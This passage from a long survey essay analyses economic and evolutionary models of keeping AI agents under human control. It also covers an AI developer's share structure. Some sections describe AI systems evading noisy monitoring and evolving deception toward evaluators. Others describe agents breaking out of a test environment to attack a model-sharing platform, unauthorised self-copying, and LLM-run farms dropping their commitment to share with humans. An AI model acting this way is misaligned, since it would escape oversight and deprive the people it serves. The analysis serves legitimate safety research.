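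The law of agency has dealt with similar conflicts between people for centuries. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies its ideas about authority, loyalty and disclosure to AI agents. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts at great speed and scale.

Liability is another weak point. Hadfield and Koh note that a human principal normally answers only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes hold people responsible for what they could not foresee or prevent. An instruction as broad as "make $1 million" makes it hard to tell what lies outside the agent's authority. They discuss a proposal to register every agent to a person who is accountable for all its actions. If that person were the investor, she would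 be responsible for decisions she does not control.

### Anthropic's share structure

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on terms that separate supplying capital from controlling the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public Class A shares, which have one vote each. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally and no claim on profits. A separate class of stock lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes unless the law requires them.

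Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. This did not deter investors, as the reported price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). At that price, the 825 million shares on offer (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) were worth about $68 billion.

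The founders' stake is much smaller than their voting power. According to Lichtenberg, each has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own about 9% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Their special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the founders' company, but the public would not gain control, because the trust would still elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

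Anthropic's shareholders knowingly gave up formal authority in exchange for a share of the profits, and humans now hold that authority. The case is therefore evidence that capital does not automatically bring control, but it is weak evidence about whether AI agents will take control. It is also unclear whether the investors made a mistake. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures fit the model's prediction that an owner loses little by giving up control when congruence is high, though founders of promising companies may simply be able to demand better terms.

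If the agents at the example investor's company run on Claude, the people who choose how to train Claude answer to Anthropic's founders and the trust. Neither the investor nor most of Anthropic's shareholders can vote those people out.

### Why legal title might stop protecting people

Up to this point the investor could still sell her shares, sue her managers or shut the company down. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such rights could also lose their force. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises their view that the economy, culture and states could each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives they face, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, as when the owner checked her agent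 less once it had improved.

Legal title depends most on governments, because a share is worth something only if a court will uphold it and somebody will enforce the ruling. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, argues that states respond to their citizens because they need them to work and pay taxes, and that a state that raised most of its revenue from AI capital would need them much less. The paper compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are better examples of a population with a comfortable income and little say in how the state is run, which an AI economy might also produce.

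People who doubt that ownership will be enough to keep control often point to Europe's landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics. Within two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries. Factories needed land, but industrialists knew far better than landlords what a factory would earn, so landlords could not set rents that captured the gain. Owners of capital may be in the same position with AI agents that are better than they are at predicting which new businesses will be profitable.

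The comparison is suggestive, but it supports more than one conclusion. Many noble families stayed rich, and their descendants live better than their ancestors did. Others lost everything to revolution or land reform, so counting only the surviving families would be misleading. In addition, the landlords' successors were other humans, who continued to rely on much the same property law.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when property law would hold between humans and AI systems that do not care about them. What the AI systems would lose without human help, plus what they would lose in a conflict, must be greater than the share of resources that humans need. Suppose that humans need 12%, and that the AI systems would lose 5% without human help and 10% in a conflict. The total of 15% is more than 12%, so property law holds. If the AI systems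 stop needing human help, they would lose only the 10% from conflict, which is less than the 12% they would gain by ignoring human property.

A much larger economy would reduce the share that humans need. If that share fell to 1%, the condition would hold even if only the cost of conflict remained. The paper rightly objects that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy people, but such an AI could still leave the 1% alone because taking it would cost more than it was worth. This protection would disappear if conflict became nearly costless for the AI systems. In that same case, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects that they might capture all physical capital and set human incomes as they pleased.

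### Advisers, guardians and voters

Owners who cannot understand their agents could hire AI advisers that can. If an adviser raised the owner's chance of being informed from 10% to 60%, the agent's choice would prevail 36% of the time instead of 81%. An adviser has an easier job than the agent, because it only has to explain and criticise proposals. The owner could therefore use a less capable system that she has tested for longer.

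The weakness of this reply is that an adviser is another agent, and some of the real authority passes to it. An adviser is more useful if its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. If each of two advisers misses one bad proposal in five, 4% of bad proposals get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they are copies with identical blind spots. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying the same agents within and between firms may make errors more correlated than they are among humans. An owner would therefore be wise to buy advice from a different developer than the one that built the system being checked.

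A second reply is that people have often kept property they were not competent to manage. Infants inherit fortunes, people with dementia keep their houses, and most shareholders could not run any of the companies they own. Guardians and trustees manage the property for them under legal duties. Some steal, but the system works well enough that few people think a child should forfeit an inheritance for being unable to manage it. Unlike the child kings whose ministers deposed them, an ordinary heir can appeal to a court with authority over whoever manages the property.

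This argument is strong as long as the judges and the police do not depend on the guardian. AI systems might have their own reasons to uphold property law if they used the same courts to deal with one another, since a court that let them take human property might later let others take theirs. However, many legal systems have protected the property of some groups while denying that protection to others, and AI systems might be able to agree on rules that covered only themselves.

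Voters do not need to own or understand anything to have power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will listen to voters less as they come to depend on them less. But that would take time, and voters could act in the meantime. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Citizens who were losing both income and influence would have good reason to interrupt that progress.

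People may also be able to keep what they care about without making most of the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity could keep control of the things that matter to it even without direct control over AI systems. The investor probably does not care which database her company uses, so Aghion and Tirole would advise her to delegate that choice and keep the decisions that matter most to her, such as whether to sell the company.

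*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegation becomes dangerous when people permanently lose the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. People often delegate while keeping those means. For a single company, the cost of replacing the agents is therefore worth tracking. If the investor kept a rival developer's agents ready and a few employees who could run the business, she might cut that cost from $3 million to $1 million. She would then have reason to step in over any loss above $1 million, if she found out about it.

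## Market selection for AI that reproduces itself

In Ely and Szentes's model economy, owners can switch off any AI system at any time, yet they end up with nothing to consume if they cannot tell exactly how each machine will behave. This happens without any machine planning it or deceiving anyone. The machines make other machines, some make slightly more than others, and buyers cannot quite tell which ones do. Ely and Szentes had made their abstract public by October 2023, and the proofs described here are those of January 2024.

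### An economy in which machines make machines

The economy has hardware, electricity and consumption goods for people. A firm combines one unit of hardware with electricity and can turn the output into new hardware or consumption goods. Hardware lasts one period, so some output has to replace it. The supply of electricity is fixed.

A machine is a unit of hardware plus the software that runs it. The owner chooses how much electricity the machine gets, and the software divides the output between new machines and goods. The software is described by a single number, *h*, which is how many new machines the machine makes before it makes any goods. Each machine copies its software onto every machine it makes. Ely and Szentes intend this as a simplified picture of any automated production that helps AI to spread, including the use of AI to train AI.

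Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 units of electricity per period and that a machine that receives *e* units produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output. If the machines share the electricity equally, the results are as follows.

| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.67 | 1,333 | 500 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
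| 1,100 | 1.90 | 2,095 | 1,100 | 995 |
| 2,000 | 1.33 | 2,667 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

People consume most when there are 1,000 machines with *h* = 1, each of which replaces itself and then makes one unit of goods. Having 10% too many machines lowers consumption by only 0.5%, so people might not notice a drift starting. With 3,000 machines, total output is 50% higher than in the efficient economy, and all of it is machines.

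Ely and Szentes test whether an equilibrium is stable by supposing that a copying error gives a few machines a different *h*. The equilibrium is unstable if those machines' descendants multiply faster than the rest. Prices can restrain an agent whose goal is fixed, as in Pinter's model, but in Ely and Szentes's model the mix of goals changes as some machines leave more copies than others.

### What happens when buyers see everything, or nothing

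If buyers can read the software perfectly, each value of *h* can have its own price. Ely and Szentes find a stable, efficient equilibrium in which machines with *h* of 1 or less sell for 1, the price of a unit of goods, and machines with a higher *h* sell for nothing. In the example, electricity then costs 1 per unit. A machine with *h* = 1.5 and one unit of electricity produces 1.5 worthless copies and 0.5 units of goods, so its owner loses 0.5. No other amount of electricity would earn a profit, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged and it makes no copies.

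Transparency makes this equilibrium possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose every machine sold for 1, whatever its software. A firm would then earn as much from making machines as from making goods, and would give the machine with *h* = 1.5 its usual electricity. That machine's descendants would spread even though everyone could see what they were.

When buyers cannot observe the software, all machines must sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The machine with *h* = 1.5 makes 1.5 copies per generation and has about 58 descendants after ten generations, while an efficient machine still has one. The efficient equilibrium is therefore unstable.

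The equilibrium with 3,000 machines is stable because each machine has only enough electricity to produce one unit of output. A machine programmed to make three copies of itself can make only one, so its line grows no faster than the others. A machine that gives a tenth of its output to people makes 0.9 copies, so its line dies out. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero in this equilibrium, so the people who own them earn nothing.

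An owner in that economy who found an efficient machine could not use it to rescue anyone, because the machine makes only one copy of itself no matter how much electricity it gets. It could spread only if people could install its software on other machines, which the model rules out.

The theorems apply to small invasions and do not describe the path between the two equilibria. As consumption fell from 1,000 towards zero, people would have time and reason to change the rules.

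### Why a small amount of noise changes the result

Between these extremes, Ely and Szentes let buyers see a noisy record. Everyone observes the number of new machines each machine produces, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. The function *G*(*x*) gives the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. In the efficient equilibrium every machine makes exactly one copy, so all readings lie between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers therefore treat any machine with a reading in that range as efficient and can penalise only readings outside it.

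Now suppose that a few machines have an *h* slightly above 1. Under the harshest possible pricing, owners scrap all the copies whenever the reading exceeds 1 + *a*. The copies escape this if *h* plus the error is at most 1 + *a*, which has probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*). The average number of surviving copies is therefore at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

When *h* is 1, this equals 1, because the error never exceeds *a*. As *h* rises, it changes at the rate

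*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *g* is the density of the error, meaning how tightly the probability is packed around each value. At *h* = 1 the rate is 1 − *g*(*a*). If the density falls smoothly to zero at the largest error, then *g*(*a*) = 0 and the rate is 1. Machines that make very slightly more than one copy then multiply, and the efficient equilibrium is unstable. The machines-only equilibrium remains stable for the same reason as before.

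Triangular noise, whose density peaks at zero and falls linearly to zero at ±*a*, shows how fast this happens. A machine that makes 1 + ε copies, with ε no larger than *a*, avoids the penalty with probability 1 − ε²/(2*a*²). Its gain is proportional to ε but its risk is proportional to ε², so a small enough deviation is always a net gain. The best ε is about *a*², and the population of deviant machines then grows by a fraction of about *a*²/2 per generation.

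| Largest error, *a* | Copies made by the fastest-growing deviant | Growth per generation | Generations to double | Generations to rise from one in a million to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.080 | 4.2% | 17 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 1.0099 | 0.50% | 140 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 13,900 | 184,000 |

Measurement that is ten times as accurate slows the deviants' growth a hundredfold but doesn't stop it. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how long a generation lasts. At *a* = 0.1, the deviants take about 1,900 years to reach 1% if a generation lasts a year, as it might for hardware, but five years if it lasts a day, as it might for software. Milder pricing would let the deviants grow faster.

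### Where the proof depends on the noise and the buyers

The last step of the proof requires the error's density to be below 1 at the edge of its range. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density and infer that it falls to zero there. But if the error is equally likely to take any value between −*a* and *a*, the density at the edge is 1/(2*a*), and the rate of change at *h* = 1 is 1 − 1/(2*a*), which is negative whenever *a* is below one half. With *a* = 0.1, a machine that makes 1.01 copies has a 5% chance of a reading above the limit, so it leaves only 0.96 surviving copies. Machines with larger deviations do worse. For this kind of noise, the efficient equilibrium is therefore stable under the harshest pricing, so the claim that only the machines-only equilibrium can be stable is false.

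Measurement errors rarely stop abruptly at a known limit, so this exception may have little practical importance. The model has a more serious weakness when the noise follows a bell curve, which has no limit. An efficient machine could then produce any reading, so buyers who are certain that every machine is efficient must attribute any reading to chance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, a machine that makes 1.5 copies would have a reading 500 standard deviations above normal and still sell at the full price. No sensible buyer would pay that, but the buyers in the model do because they give no weight to the possibility that copying errors exist.

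A regulator who did expect errors could do much better than the market with the same readings. With triangular noise and *a* = 0.1, for example, efficient machines can have readings of up to 1.1. If the regulator scraps every machine whose maker had a reading above 1.095, machines of the type that survives best make about 1.005 copies each and, after the scrapping, exactly replace themselves. Every other type shrinks. The economy stays very close to the efficient one and wastes about 0.5% of its new machines. With bell-curve noise and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best cutoff wastes about 2%.

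Individual buyers would not enforce such a rule. A machine with a reading of 1.097 is almost certainly good, and any buyer would be glad to get it at a discount. The harm from occasionally keeping a bad one falls on everyone later. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that separate buyers who each look for a bargain cannot contain these machines, but it does not show that noisy monitoring must fail.

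### Who controls the software and the electricity

The assumption that people cannot change the software matters even more. If owners could reinstall the original software on some fraction of new machines each generation, errors would stop accumulating once that fraction exceeded the deviants' advantage. In the triangular example with *a* = 0.1 and the harshest pricing, reinstalling it on one new machine in 200 would be enough. Without any information about the machines, owners in the numerical example would have to reinstall it on more than half of all new machines, because a deviant that turned all its output into copies would double every generation at first.

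The assumption is wrong for most current AI, because companies train the models and choose which to release. It would become more realistic if AI systems trained their own successors and nobody understood the results well enough to correct them. Reinstallation also works only if deviant software cannot interfere with it.

Ely and Szentes describe human control of electricity as apparently the best case for humans. But the owners in the model control it separately, each for profit. A body that rationed electricity for all of them could enforce the cutoff above. Machines that could obtain their own power, however, would escape even the harshest prices, and perhaps only other agents could then restrain them, as in Chassang's model.

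### Is AI bred or does it evolve in the wild?

The firms in this economy are somewhat like breeders, since they decide which machines get the electricity to reproduce. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether this kind of breeding would keep AI serving people.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent planners direct it. Developers and customers want docile, obedient AI and select for those traits, as people did with domestic animals, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AI could be a grave danger if it reproduced without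 human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. According to the 2026 Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

A small experiment fits their view that the result depends on what breeders reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), two populations of language-model agents started with the same characteristics. When the market rewarded accuracy, the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%. When it selected on token use, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% and token use fell from 309 to 160. A third condition without selection produced no significant change. These results suggest that selection benefits owners only if they reward the traits they want.

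In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a more worried account in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think AI that can evolve may soon emerge from current trends. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections to the comparison with domestic animals and answers each one.

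One objection is that farmers selected cows for milk and maize for size, neither of which made them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry replies that people have bred chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. But chess is a weak test because a chess program can only choose moves. The ability to write code and find weaknesses in other computers is useful to customers and would also help a system escape.

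The trio also point out that anyone can copy and modify models whose developers have published them. Users, hobbyists and criminals then select for different things, which the trio think is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders created medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and that their purposes were still human ones. He adds that diverse breeders should make it less likely that AI converges on one selfish type. The example with the cutoff suggests that human purposes don't guarantee a result people want, since every buyer in it has an ordinary human purpose and the population still drifts towards machines that none of them wants. Dog breeders have an advantage over those buyers, however, because they choose which animals to mate.

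The third objection is that AI will evolve resistance to imperfect control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institute, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and recommends that central human control over the reproduction of AI be "absolute and complete". The regulator's cutoff was imperfect and still worked, but only because the machines could not influence their readings. Under the same rule, machines that each made 1.5 copies but had the readings of an efficient machine would increase in number by almost 50% a generation. How strict control has to be therefore depends on whether the systems can affect the evidence about themselves.

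The two sides disagree about how close present methods are to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards one. It repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests it. Boudry notes that human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. He contrasts this system with Tierra, a digital world whose programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them.

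Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will only ever be able to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, so rare and catastrophic failures may escape testing. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants this but points out that breeders managed well enough for millennia without knowing any genetics. Both are partly right, because outward behaviour is a good guide to whether a dog bites, since its owner sees it every day, but a poor guide to a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

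### Whether self-copying has begun

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that the ability makes an ecosystem possible. Boudry thinks somebody will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders.

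Harmful traits might also spread without whole systems being copied. Chassang discusses the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that had broken out of a test environment. Official reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. He finds it more plausible that deviant agents with visible successes and access to message boards persuaded others to adopt their ideas. If so, reinstalling the original software would not be enough to remove those ideas, because an agent could pick them up again from messages or stored notes.

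Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check directly for the ingredients of evolution. Regulators would ask whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist from one version to the next, how those vary, what determines which variants survive, and what the system can reach, such as cloud computers or robots. Developers would also have to keep records of descent that cover prompts, memories and tools. An owner could use these records to trace where a trait came from, which Ely and Szentes's buyers cannot do because they see only how many machines the last machine made.

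### When AI designs its own successors

In Ely and Szentes's economy, a new machine differs from its maker only by accident. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that deliberately design the next generation, which may have little in common with them. He represents all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree on which no program recurs. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, which he calls the program's fitness, but not what those descendants are like.

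If *y*ₙ(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, *f*ₙ its fitness and *Q*ₘₙ the probability that it designs program *m*, then

*y*ₘ(*t*+1) = Σ *Q*ₘₙ × *f*ₙ × *y*ₙ(*t*)

where the sum is over all programs *n*. What matters in the long run is a program's "lineage exponent", the average growth factor of its line of descendants over many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.1. A's line is twice as large after one generation, but after nine generations B's is larger, and from then on A's share shrinks towards zero. Owners who give computing power to the best present system may therefore be helping a line that goes nowhere.

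Selection does not always improve fitness in this model. A program may design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and if there are no other lines, fitness can fall to zero. Harris finds that this is prevented if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all exact copies of it. If fitness also has an upper limit, the locked copies preserve the best programs found so far, and almost the whole population eventually has a fitness close to the highest among reachable programs.

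This helps people only if fitness measures what they want. Suppose the humans who allocate computing power reward usefulness but also unknowingly reward deception. Harris proves that if fitness is the sum of the two, and programs can approach the maximum of both at once, selection pushes both usefulness and deception to their maximum.

His assumption that programs can have both is generous. Suppose an honest program scores 8 for usefulness and 0 for deception, while a deceptive one scores 5 and 4. The deceptive program's locked copies outgrow the honest program's by a factor of 9/8 per generation. If they start as one in 1,000, they are the majority after 59 generations, and average usefulness is falling from 8 toward 5. In Ely and Szentes's economy, reinstalling software restores a program that people chose, but a locked copy preserves whichever program won the most computing power, even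 if that program is deceptive.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests, such as scores on well-defined tasks, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, although he accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Ely and Szentes's model gives a reason not to rely on this remedy alone, because its buyers go by a count of machines rather than an opinion, and selection still works against them. High average fitness also gives no protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

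The model also leaves out communication between programs and their responses to what humans do. A program that could work out which tests determined its computing power might design successors to pass those tests and behave differently elsewhere. Owners would still decide how much computing power each line of programs received, but they would base that decision mostly on evidence the programs had chosen.

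## Whether AI agents can hold one another to serving humans

Humans decide who gets computing power in Harris's model and who gets electricity in Ely and Szentes's. Chassang removes both kinds of control. People supply only the first version of each agent's constitution, a short list of written principles the agent consults before acting. Chassang asks whether the agents will keep sending output to humans once those principles can change.

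### The farming game

Half of the agents manage barley farms and half manage hops farms. In each round, a farm plants a seed and harvests a crop. The game then pairs each barley farm at random with a hops farm, and the two can make beer from their crops only if both agree to trade. Each farm sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. A fixed number of farms close every round, and new ones replace them. A farm's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to the amount it invested, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

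In the mathematical version, a farm chooses the share *s* of its beer to send so as to maximise

log(1 − *s*) + α log *s*

where α is the weight its constitution puts on humans. The best share is α/(1 + α), so a farm with α = 1 sends half and a farm with α = 0 sends nothing.

Principles that call for sharing with humans spread more slowly because sharing leaves less to invest. If 99 farms send half of their beer to humans and one farm keeps everything, the selfish farm invests twice as much as any other. If 40% of farms close each round, as in Chassang's simulation, the selfish farm and its descendants are the majority after 15 rounds, ignoring luck.

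Chassang points out that cooperation between people is easier to explain, because a group whose members help one another usually does better than one whose members don't. Sending beer to humans doesn't benefit the farms, individually or as a group.

### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Farms can discipline one another only by refusing to trade. Suppose every farm sends half of its beer to humans and refuses any partner that does not. A lone selfish farm then has nobody to trade with and dies out. But a farm that shares its beer and trades with anyone does as well as its neighbours when there are no selfish farms, and slightly better when a few appear, because it trades with them too. Selection therefore never removes such farms. Once they make up more than half of the population, a selfish farm outgrows the farms that share, because it makes more than half as much beer as they do and invests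 all of it.

The same difficulty arises in explaining human cooperation. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) discusses "second-order free riders", people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. A second rule, to refuse partners that would trade with selfish farms, catches farms without the first rule but not farms without the second. Chassang proves that adding more rules of this kind never helps. No farm checks for the last rule in the chain, so a farm can drop it without losing trading partners. The rule before it then becomes the last and can be dropped in the same way. A population of selfish farms, by contrast, is stable, because a newcomer that shares has less to invest and one that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

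A rule that refers to itself closes the chain. Norm enforcers trade only with farms that share, that refuse farms that don't, and that have this very rule. Dropping any part of the norm now violates it. If a fraction ε of the farms drops some part, the norm enforcers trade only with one another and invest (1 − *s*)(1 − ε) each on average. The deviants can trade only among themselves, so they invest at most ε each. They therefore shrink as long as

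ε < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

which is one third when farms share half. Norm enforcers could survive the simultaneous defection of almost a third of all farms.

Language models seem able to follow such norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents evolved "metanorms" and punished those who failed to punish defectors.

### What repeated mutation does to the norm

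But mutations keep occurring, and in a finite population a few selfish farms may spread by luck. According to *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021), however large the population, checking that a rare invader fails is not generally enough to establish evolutionary stability. Selfish farms need to reach one third of the population before they grow faster than norm enforcers. After a selfish takeover, norm enforcers would need to reach two thirds before they grow faster than selfish farms, so restoring the norm is much harder.

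Chassang calculates how much harder for a population of *N* farms in which one farm closes at a time. Mutations are so rare that one type takes over completely before the next mutation occurs. A single selfish farm takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability

(2 − *s*)^−(*N* − 1)

and a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability

[(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)]^(*N* − 1)

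With ten farms and half of the beer shared, these are 1.5^−9, or 2.6%, and (1/3)^9, or 0.005%. The first is 512 times the second. If mutations in each direction are equally common, norm enforcers make up the population about 0.2% of the time (1/513) in the long run.

In larger populations, the enforcers' long-run share of the time is even smaller, but the population may also take far longer to settle into that long-run pattern. With 100 farms, a single selfish mutant has about a 4 in a billion billion chance of taking over. The proposition shows which side has the advantage when mutations are rare, but it gives little indication of how soon the norm would collapse.

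If the norm requires farms to share a tenth of their beer instead of half, norm enforcers hold the population of ten 28% of the time. Humans then receive 2.8% of potential output on average, compared with 0.1% when the norm demands half.

### Enforcing only from a large majority

Norm enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they give beer away and refuse most of the trades on offer. Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" norm enforcer, which behaves exactly like a selfish farm while its type is rare. Once pragmatic farms reach a threshold of at least one half of the population, they trade only with one another. They start to share only when their majority is large enough that they can share and still grow at least as fast as selfish farms. If they eventually share half, they must make up at least two thirds of the population.

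Suppose that in a population of ten farms, the pragmatic ones restrict their trade when they make up at least 50% of the population, and send half of their beer to humans when they make up at least 85%, which here means at least nine farms. Chassang's method then gives these figures.

| | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one selfish farm takes over from them | 2.6% | 0.2% |
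| Chance that one of them takes over a selfish population | 0.005% | 14% |
| Share of the time they hold the population | 0.2% | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second row. A lone pragmatic farm grows as fast as its selfish neighbours, so pragmatic farms can reach half of the population by luck, after which selection favours them. Chassang proves that pragmatic farms hold the population at least half of the time, whatever its size, provided the thresholds meet the conditions above. However, humans get nothing from pragmatic farms while these are in the minority.

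People seem to punish in a similar way. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd et al., 2010) models groups of 18 in which willing punishers first signal and then act only if enough others have signalled. When punishers are rare, they lose something by signalling but avoid a harmful fight that they would lose. The model also assumes that the punishers' combined losses from punishing one person fall as more people join in. Even so, punishers could spread from very small numbers only if relatives were somewhat more likely than chance to end up in the same group. Chassang's farms have no counterpart to this.

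The result for pragmatic farms also assumes that farms rediscover the norm as often as they lose it. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reworked two classic models with other plausible patterns of mutation and found less cooperation in both. The ten pragmatic farms would still hold the population 86% of the time if farms lost the norm ten times as often as they regained it. They would hold it less than half the time only if farms lost the norm more than 63 times as often as they regained it.

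### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang then had an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, run 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm had its own yields for five colours of seed, and its agent could learn these yields only by planting the seeds. An agent could see its partner's constitution before agreeing to trade. After each round, 40 farms closed.

Each agent's only memory was its constitution, which could hold up to ten principles. In every round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch, using only that round's events, so an average of 2.5 of the 100 farms had their sharing principle overwritten each round. Every agent also revised its whole constitution, under instructions to keep what was there and add what it had learned.

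All farms in a run started with the same constitution. Altruists had principles to return at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers also rejected partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also required partners to be selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one". The table gives averages over ten runs for each constitution.

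| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The share sent to humans declined over time under all four constitutions. For the first three, it averaged about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Pragmatic norm enforcers sent a larger share than both other kinds of enforcer throughout. If every farm had kept trading and returned half of its beer, humans would have received about 8,500 units, roughly twice what they received under the best constitution.

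Stricter norms also reduced total output, because farms turned down trades that would have made beer. Norm enforcers produced 23% less beer than altruists. They sent humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did but almost the same amount, and the small difference in amount could easily be chance. The pragmatic farms' lead over both is more convincing, with a p-value of about 5%.

Few constitutions became openly selfish. Late in the runs, many still mentioned humans, but their commitments had weakened, become conditional, or been replaced by notes about growth and seeds. Farms kept rejecting partners for longer than they kept sharing. Humans then lost out in two ways, because farms refused trades and sent humans little of the beer they did make.

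The ranking held up fairly well with other models. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, an open model, the shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. Pragmatic farms also ranked first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, but in one variant ordinary enforcers ranked above norm enforcers, 28.5% to 26.0%.

It is less clear that pragmatic farms did better for the reason the theory gives. Their constitution required them to share 30% even with partners that made no commitment, whereas in the theory they share nothing while they are rare. Unlike the others, they also saw the average share sent to humans in the previous round, and they relaxed their trading rules when it was below 40%. Four of their five principles mentioned sharing or selective trade, compared with one of the altruists' two, so an agent that lost its main sharing principle could still infer from the others that sharing mattered.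 A constitution that simply repeated the sharing rule in several forms would test whether this redundancy explains part of the gain.

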